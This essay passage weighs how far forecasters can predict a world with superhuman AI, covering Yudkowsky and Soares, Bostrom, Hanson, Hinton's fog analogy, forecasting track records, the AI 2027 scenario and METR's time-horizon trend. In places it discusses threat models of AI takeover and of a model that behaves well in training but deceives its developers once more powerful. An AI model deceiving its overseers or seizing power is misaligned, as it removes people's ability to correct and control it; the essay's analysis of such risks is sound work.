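All of this holds for AI on well-defined tasks. If developers train a system to find software flaws, we can predict that a stronger version will find more of them without knowing which ones it will find or how. Forecasts of time horizons work the same way. All of this holds much less well for AI acting in the wider world. Developers shape a model's aims through examples and rewards, but they have no reliable way to tell which aims resulted. We also have no record of earlier contests between people and machines that are better than them at nearly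 everything.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this ignorance matters less than it seems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish easy calls from hard calls. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though predicting where each molecule will go is hopeless. They treat the date of superintelligence and the steps by which it would defeat humanity as hard calls, but the defeat itself as an easy one. They argue that predicting the defeat doesn't require knowing the AI's goal, because almost any goal pursued by a powerful enough mind calls for matter and energy that people also need, and very few goals include keeping people alive.

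The ice cube and the chess game are both easy to predict, but for different reasons. The ice melts without anyone aiming for it, because the arrangements of molecules in which it has melted vastly outnumber the rest, whereas the chess forecast requires a player with a particular aim. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two kinds of reasoning. They count over possible goals, as a physicist counts over arrangements, and then assume that the AI pursues its goal well. The counting step is the weaker one, because physicists know how to weight arrangements of molecules, but nobody has a comparable way to weight the goals that training produces. Training also doesn't pick goals at random, since developers keep rewarding behaviour that people like. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave quite differently once it has more power. That may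 be true, but it is a claim about how training works, which researchers can investigate now. The chess comparison isn't evidence for or against it.

Chess supports a narrower claim. If an AI is far more capable than people in every way that matters to a conflict, and its aims conflict with theirs, people should expect to lose even if nobody can say how. This is a substantive prediction about events after the vertical, and a person can make it without being nearly as clever as the AI.

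### Bostrom on values

Nick Bostrom, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, distinguished three claims: Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He was not at all sure that Unpredictability held even if the other two did. Unpredictability is a much stronger claim than ignorance, because it means that nobody can know anything about the later world, however hard they try. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, because no action taken beforehand would have foreseeable effects afterwards.

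This shows that hardly anyone believes the claim, including Vinge. He wrote in 1998 that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one, which is a prediction about what follows. It doesn't prove the claim false, because the world might really be that hopeless.

Bostrom then predicted that people will create the first superintelligence, so they may be able to influence what it values, and that its technology will give it great power to make the world match those values. The future might therefore follow one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each ending in the state of the world that is best according to some plausible value. A forecaster would need to work out what the creators care about rather than follow the superintelligence's reasoning.

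Bostrom allowed for an exception in which a serious mistake gives the machine values nobody intended. That exception could easily be the normal case for systems whose aims come out of training. Bostrom also admitted that knowing what a superintelligence values might not help much. If it wanted to maximize pleasure in the universe, we would still have trouble working out what arrangement of matter that required, and we couldn't imagine what the experiences were like. So at best, the track hypothesis predicts the general direction of the future and very little of its content.

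Another of Bostrom's predictions requires less information about a superintelligence's values. He thought it would probably spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because extra resources serve a great many aims. Astronomers have seen no sign of another civilisation doing this. Vinge had suggested that other civilisations might exist but be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, and Vinge told another commentator that self-destruction would better explain the silence. The lack of any sign is evidence against Bostrom's forecast if civilisations that reach superintelligence are common, but it isn't evidence either way if we are the first in a very large region of space.

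### Hanson on goldfish and wages

Vinge's favourite analogy was a goldfish, which can't understand a conversation between two people in the same room. Hanson objected that goldfish can't follow the conversation because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, and people can. Human language and logic are general enough to describe many kinds of mind, including ones much more capable than ours in some respects. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does, so a superintelligence should be compared with all of humanity, including its libraries and computers.

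Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the online discussion that followed, argued that an animal's simple model of people can still be useful. A butterfly models a person as something large that might be dangerous, and fleeing from people helps it avoid some nets. By the same reasoning, we might predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that our own concepts cover.

But the rest may matter more. Fleeing from large animals doesn't protect a butterfly from pesticide or a ploughed meadow, which kill far more butterflies than nets do. Hanson's argument has a similar gap, because understanding an explanation is different from predicting. Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could never have found. If a superintelligence could explain its plans to us afterwards, Hanson would be right that we could understand them, but the forecaster would still have been surprised.

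Vinge admitted to having no decisive argument against Hanson, only an intuition. Over the previous five or ten years, Vinge had also come to find a less mysterious picture more plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good "intuition" from the rest of the system. Vinge was prepared to defend the claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable, which is much weaker than "completely unknowable" and much easier to believe. Vinge also said that nothing had to become infinite, and that "singularity" was a metaphor for the place where a simple, smooth model fails, which is how Ord treats an asymptote.

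Hanson also used ordinary economics, which predicts prices and quantities without requiring knowledge of what anyone is thinking. If faster or cleverer machines make calculation cheaper, world output jumps once, but the growth rate afterwards needn't be any higher. That undercuts Vinge's expectation of upheaval within days or months, but only if the cost falls just once. If each fall in cost keeps leading to another, the outcome again depends on the uncertain exponent in the growth equation.

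Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies the same approach at length to a world of human minds copied onto computers. The central step in its argument is that if anyone can run another copy of a good engineer for $2 an hour, no employer has to pay $50 for the same work, and competition pushes the wage down towards $2. The argument doesn't depend on what the engineer is thinking about or whether any of us could understand it.

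Economic forecasting depends on many buyers and sellers, enforceable property and no law against copying. Bostrom suspected in 1998 that there might not be several independent agents left to compete. If a single AI controlled all the computers, there would be no labour market and no wage to predict. Economics is therefore more useful for predicting a world with cleverer minds than one without markets, and a forecaster who uses it has to explain why markets would still exist.

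### Limits set by physics

Nielsen suggested looking for things that no mind can do. As far as anyone can tell, even a superintelligence can't send a signal faster than light. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times as fast as its human keepers. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like 18 and a half hours to such a mind. Two of these minds on opposite sides of the planet could exchange messages but couldn't hold a conversation. A large, fast superintelligence would therefore probably have to let its distant parts act with some independence, whatever its goals.

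People can discover limits like this well before the technology they constrain exists. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed, using only principles known since the 1920s, that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen took this as a sign that people could work through existing theories to learn much more about what superintelligence can't do.

Vinge agreed that some goals would remain out of reach, but said extreme successes were still possible. The main weakness of physical limits as a forecasting tool is that they rule out a few things with great confidence but leave an enormous range of futures open. Similarly, the size of the world economy sets a latest date for Nvidia's growth to slow, but the slowdown could come earlier. Nielsen was also unsure that anyone could say much about the social, political and economic institutions of such a world, which are what most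 people want to know about.

### Hinton's fog

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to make deep learning work, has compared the future with fog. The comparison comes from the last lecture of a 2012 online course on neural networks, *The Fog of Progress*. Hinton asks the audience to imagine driving at night behind another car. In clear air, the light that reaches you from its tail lamps falls with the square of the distance. Fog also absorbs a fixed fraction of the light in every metre, so the light you receive is proportional to

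e^(−d/L) / d²

where d is the distance and L measures how far light gets through the fog. When d is small, the first factor is close to 1 and the fog hardly matters. When d is large, it overwhelms everything else. Suppose L is 50 metres. Compared with a car 50 metres ahead, a car at 400 metres sends you 1/64 as much light on a clear night and about 1/70,000 as much in the fog. A driver who has learned how lamps fade at short range, and extrapolates, will expect to see a car that is completely invisible.

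Hinton argued that exponential progress limits how far ahead people can forecast. He thought anyone could make a good guess about the next model of phone, and he was confident that large neural networks would do amazing things within five years, but he regarded their long-term future as a total mystery.

The fog argument does not depend on a superhuman mind, so it would apply equally to a technology that people developed entirely by themselves. It also puts the limit in a different place. Vinge's wall is fixed at an event, so we get closer to it every year until we reach it, while the fog moves forward with the forecaster. A forecaster in 2026 can see a few years ahead, just as one in 2012 could, but is looking at years that the earlier forecaster could not see. On this view, the vertical makes no special difference to prediction, and forecasts should get vaguer with distance both before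 and after it.

Farmer and Lafond's formula supports Hinton's comparison with fog. Far enough ahead, the possible error in ordinary units grows by roughly the same factor every year, much as fog dims a lamp by the same factor with every metre of distance.

A steeper curve might shorten how far ahead we can predict. Suppose, for illustration, that we can foresee the effects of about six doublings in time horizon before the uncertainty becomes too great. At seven months per doubling, that is three and a half years, and at 3.6 months it is less than two. If doublings kept getting shorter, the period we could predict would shrink with them, until a minimum generation time kept both from shrinking further. We could easily mistake this loss of foresight for a real barrier ahead.

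The comparison with fog is weaker in one respect, because how well we can predict something depends on what it is as well as how far ahead it lies. Fog hides a lorry and a bicycle at about the same distance if their lamps are alike, but we can predict the speed of light for any future date and can barely predict share prices a month ahead.

### Which statements survive

The table applies these arguments to some statements about a world that contains minds much more capable than ours.

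| Statement | Does it survive? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A question to the nearest star takes more than eight years to answer. | Yes | The speed of light |
| Much of what happens will surprise the people who forecast it. | Yes | Vinge's mild claim |
| If such a mind competes with us for something we both want, it will probably win. | Yes, as a conditional | The chess argument |
| If anyone can copy a skilled worker for $2 an hour, wages for that work will fall towards $2. | Yes, as a conditional | Competition, property and legal copying |
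| The AI will spread into space. | Partly | Its having one of the many goals that extra resources serve |
| Everyone will die, or everyone will be rich. | Not without more evidence | The AI's goals, or who controls it |
| World output will grow 40% in the third year after the transition. | No | A precise path through the thickest fog |
| The AI will cure ageing before it builds its first fusion plant. | No | Its particular choices, like a champion's moves |
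| Nothing at all can be known about such a world. | No | The rows above are counterexamples |

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defends a statement close to the second row. It argues that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that we cannot now conceive of, and can expect profound changes as a result, even though we cannot say what those ideas will be.

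Conditional statements are the most useful and the easiest to misuse. A forecaster doesn't need superhuman intelligence to say "if AI competes with us, it will win," but turning that into a forecast requires a probability that AI will compete with us. Forecasters can find evidence for that probability before the vertical, in how companies train their models, what those models do when nobody seems to be watching, and who is allowed to run them.

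## Silence, odds or scenarios: what a forecaster should say

A forecaster who stops where a curve goes vertical is choosing to stay silent, because people can make some well-supported statements about a world that contains superhuman minds. The forecaster could give a wide range of dates with odds, make a conditional forecast, or write a scenario. Silence can mislead people as badly as a confident date, even though it looks more cautious.

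### What forecasters leave out

A forecaster can decline to say when something will happen, what will happen, or how likely it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are confident that superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they leave out the date. METR leaves out the outcome. It publishes a dated trend in time horizons but doesn't date the trend's effects on jobs or safety. Others describe dated futures in detail but won't say how likely each is. That commits them to very little, because almost any later event is compatible with a story they only called possible.

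| What the forecaster offers | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trend | "The best models will have time horizons of about 270 hours in a year." | Much slower or faster growth |
| A wide distribution | Eli Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder, June 2027 to October 2070 | An arrival outside the range |
| A conditional forecast | "If AI can finish month-long projects alone, software companies will hire fewer beginners." | AI reaches that point and hiring holds up |
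| A scenario | The month-by-month story in *AI 2027* | Events that differ in ways that matter, since some details will always be wrong |

People who dislike numbers can still give a rough distribution in words. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin said that full automation of AI research would be shocking in 2026, imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. In January, Wiblin had attached each word to a date at least a year later, so listeners could see how far the forecast had moved. But "imaginable" may mean 5% to one listener and 30% to another.

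### The case for saying nothing

The argument for stopping at the vertical has four premises:

1. We have no data from the world beyond it.
2. A detailed account of that world persuades people more than its probability warrants.
3. A weak forecast about the far future discredits a sound one about the near future.
4. Nobody can score the far forecast in time to correct the person who made it.

Argument doesn't seem to make up for the lack of data. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their skill at prediction, spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group persuaded the other much.

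Forecasters never have data from the future, so they have to judge which of the things they have observed will still hold. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a reply that optimists make to sceptics about long-range forecasting. To give no weight at all to forecasters with good records, you have to be certain that a sudden break has made everything they learned useless. Dismissing their forecasts because "we have no data" therefore takes more certainty than it might seem. But the reply doesn't show how much weight the past deserves, and for a world run by superhuman minds it might be very little.

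Detailed scenarios are a worry because each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole story. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. People often overlook this. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that, in the following year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a suspension was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, although its event was a special case of the other one.

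However, the 11% is the chance of the whole scenario, not just its ending. If AI could replace programmers by many routes, the chance that it does may be far higher than the chance of any one route. A future in which AI stalls and life goes on as before also takes many steps, though people rarely multiply the probabilities of those steps.

The risk to a forecaster's reputation is harder to dismiss. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the journalist Clara Collier recalls that many readers of *AI 2027* saw a science-fiction story and asked why they should trust it. Parts of it struck her the same way. But a forecast that does well can also add to a forecaster's credibility. Collier found *AI 2027* more worrying after she checked Kokotajlo's earlier scenario against events and saw that it had done well. A forecaster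 can limit the damage by labelling the far part of a forecast as speculation, although readers who pass the forecast on may drop the label.

Forecasters in the survey of 2025 AI progress that Epoch AI reviewed made predictions about benchmarks, cyberattacks and revenue over a single year, so they soon learned how accurate they had been. A forecast about the 2030s can't be scored yet. Even a short deadline helps only if the wording is clear. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions every year, marked this false "in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about which code Amodei had meant.

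We can instead score forecasters on short-range questions and give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do well. This works only if skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

### Judgement over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues tested this using forecasts collected from 47 people in 1988 and 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

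They used the Brier score, which is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For comparison, they scored a simple rule that gave every case the average frequency of change over the period. The rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody knew those frequencies beforehand.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
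|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasters' errors grew about two and a half times between 5 and 25 years. Part of that growth came from harder questions rather than worse judgement, because more countries change over a longer period. The rule's errors grew too. At 25 years, nuclear specialists' errors were still only half the rule's. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the rule shrank from a third to about an eighth.

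The results are also weak evidence, from only two topics, that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges. Nuclear specialists were slightly ahead of other forecasters at five years and further ahead at 25, while border specialists had no advantage at any range.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had only 15 nuclear specialists and that its coarse scale led forecasters to enter zero for 65% of their answers. They also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. World population also changes slowly, and a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, included in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, was about 4% too high. Such cases show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead, but AI changes much faster than borders do. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* may be harder to get right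 than the 2021 scenario because it covers more technological change, though over fewer years.

A good record on ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts a catastrophe. Nuclear specialists rated nuclear war less likely over 10 and 25 years than other forecasters did, and scored better because none happened. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had a worse average Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. For a war within a century, the two groups gave almost the same odds, 40% and 42%, so their records were no help in choosing between them.

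### What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022

AI researchers have answered long-range questions too, with very uneven results. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median answers with events up to mid-2023. The answers were too early on six milestones and too late on six, usually by only a little. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year Alexander's judges decided it could.

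Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and this time the forecasts were poor. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came late. Respondents expected AI to reach World Series of Poker standard in 2027, though an AI had beaten a champion in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

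Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. If someone always answers "about six years" for a moderately hard problem and AI solves it in 2023, their 2016 forecast will look prescient and their 2022 forecast foolish. Between the two surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, which we would expect if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and the six-year shift we would expect if they always gave the same number of years. The first survey was far too cautious about mathematics. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and the 2022 median was 2037. By May 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points.

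The surveys also asked about AI's general ability in two ways. One question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other asked when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The later figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who explain the gap partly by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But the wording Alexander quotes is only about whether someone could build them. Machines that do every task better than people could also do every occupation, so the dates in the last column should be no later than those beside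 them, yet they are 69 to 104 years later.

I would give these headline dates very little weight. But we know how unreliable they are only because the researchers answered. If they had all declined, nobody could have found the contradiction or noticed that they were misjudging the pace of AI. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project responded sensibly to the disagreement among experts by building its own forecast rather than giving up on forecasting.

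### The year missing from Kokotajlo's scenario

Kokotajlo (2021) instead wrote a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as true, wrote a history of 2023 on top of it, and continued to 2026. Looking back with Collier, he could claim several successes. He had expected developers in 2025 to care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He was wrong that AI propaganda would divide the internet into separate political territories and that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024.

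The scenario stops at the end of 2026, but Kokotajlo did not object in principle to forecasting further. In his introduction, he promised to continue to "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." and explained that he was publishing the first five years early to get feedback. In a later comment, he gave another reason for stopping, which was that AI takes over in his draft of 2027 and he had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about. He never finished that chapter.

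Leaving out the ending misled people. Kokotajlo thought many readers who expected transformative AI to be at least 20 years away had found the scenario about right. They hadn't noticed that the abilities it described for 2026 were, in his view, nearly enough for a takeover. He put the ending on record only after ChatGPT came out, so he can't claim the same credit for it as for the yearly forecasts he published in 2021.

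*AI 2027* continues through the period that the earlier scenario left out. The summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the story as a best guess informed by trends, wargames and expert feedback. The story splits into two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

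The two endings show that the outcome depends partly on what people decide. But the story doesn't give odds for them, and a reader could easily assume they are equally likely. Both endings also follow the same rapid takeoff in 2027, so the story shows uncertainty only at the last step, although the earlier dates were at least as doubtful.

Scenarios may mainly help the people who write them. Kokotajlo told Collier that he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how companies would respond, because he had reached that point in the story. Writing out each step can also show that a future you had dismissed is coherent, or that one you expected isn't. Kokotajlo recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary odds, and accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

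### What silence costs

Readers of an unfinished forecast fill in the rest themselves. Some assume that nothing changes, as many of Kokotajlo's readers apparently did. Alexander writes that when people are told only that nobody knows when AI will arrive, some conclude that it must be far away because nobody has shown it to be near, and others conclude the reverse. Even a poor forecast makes these conclusions harder to draw because it gives people specific dates to argue about. Nearly everyone knows enough to make a rough forecast. If asked whether AI that outperforms people at everything is more likely to arrive in 20 seconds or in 20 years, most would choose 20 years.

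"We don't know" can be informative if the speaker explains which evidence is missing. Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works on AI governance for the US government. Christiano wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that we "no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Without naming a year, he warned that we were flying blind and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

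Governments can't put off decisions until forecasters are comfortable giving odds. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. Judged on money alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is more than 1%. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, even if all its advisers have refused to give a number. We can't always infer the odds officials have in mind from their choice because, as Sarma and colleagues note, officials with the same forecast may have different aims, budgets and tolerance for risk.

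Stated odds can also be checked against one another. If an event has the same probability f every year, its probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance each year that AI automates its own research compounds to about 65% over ten years. A forecaster who gives 10% a year but 30% over ten years has to change one of the numbers or explain why the yearly chance will fall. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the nuclear specialists' answers came closest to compounding this way, and the specialists were also the most accurate forecasters on nuclear questions.

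Splitting a forecast into conditions exposes disagreements that don't show in the overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other puts survival at 90% and the chance of then getting the bomb at 20%. Two people who each put the risk from AI at 18% could differ just as much, and would probably want different policies.

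Conditional forecasts are also the easiest kind for officials to use. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning to military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which nobody postpones until experts agree on how likely the crisis is. They suggest deciding in advance which events would make a government rethink, such as AI completing multi-week software projects alone. A two-week project takes 80 hours at 40 hours a week. METR's 27-hour horizon would reach 80 hours in under six months at the recent pace and in about 11 months at the older one. A government that adopted this trigger should therefore have its plans ready in 2027, although a 50% success rate on METR's tasks is a much lower standard than dependable work without supervision.

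These arguments are a good reason to keep forecasting past the point where the curve goes vertical, but they don't justify extending it that far. The forecaster can instead give conditional forecasts and rough odds, and say that these now rest on judgement.

### A trend without an outcome, an outcome without a date

METR's practice shows how much a forecaster can say without predicting consequences. In one of the 2025 forecasts that jessicata collected, METR said that if the trend of the previous six years continued to the end of the decade, AI would be able to carry out month-long projects on its own. The forecast includes a condition, an ability and a deadline, but no prediction of what companies or governments would do with such systems.

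In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked outside forecasters, eight experts and ten superforecasters, how likely rapid acceleration and various social effects would be, given several hypothetical evaluation results. This separates the measurements from opinions about their consequences, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. With so few respondents, the study is more useful as a model for later surveys than as a source of odds.

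Mowshowitz went much further within days of METR's November report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation from this estimate put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that such self-improvement would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz also acknowledged that companies could stop, that the estimates could be wrong and that bottlenecks could appear. METR's measurement is some evidence about the date but hardly any about whether people would survive, so that claim needs separate support even for a reader who fully trusts METR.

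Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about survival without giving a date, so they cannot miss a deadline. A year without catastrophe also does not count against them, because the claim applies only once somebody builds superintelligence.

Whether leaving out dates or consequences does more harm depends on the audience. A legislator deciding whether to ban superintelligence needs to know what it would do more than when it would arrive. A warning with no date is nearly useless to a student choosing a six-year course or a city planning a power station. A trend in AI performance on software tasks may be a better guide for them, even though it is narrow.

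### A model statement on time horizons

A public statement about METR's trend can be short and still keep measurement apart from projection. The version below uses the figures from Kinniment and colleagues and stops after one year, because projections at the recent and long-run growth rates drift much further apart after that. Its odds that the recent pace will last come from Lindy's Law. A forecaster speaking in early December 2026 might say:

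> METR measures how long software tasks can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI models fail half of them. In November 2026 it reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. I project about 270 hours for November 2027 if that pace continues, or about 90 hours if growth returns to its average since 2019, though the result could fall outside that range. Both projections assume a constant doubling time, tasks of the same kind, and no chip shortage or agreement among companies to slow down. Going only by how long the recent pace has lasted, I give it about three chances in four of lasting the year. I don't extend the trend beyond November 2027 because my method can't support a longer forecast, though I don't expect progress to stop there. I also don't use the trend to date the automation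 of AI research, because that requires choosing what to work on, and METR has only a few tests of that kind of judgement. If AI starts completing multi-week projects without supervision, governments and companies should revise any plan that assumes slow change, even if nobody can tell them what comes next.
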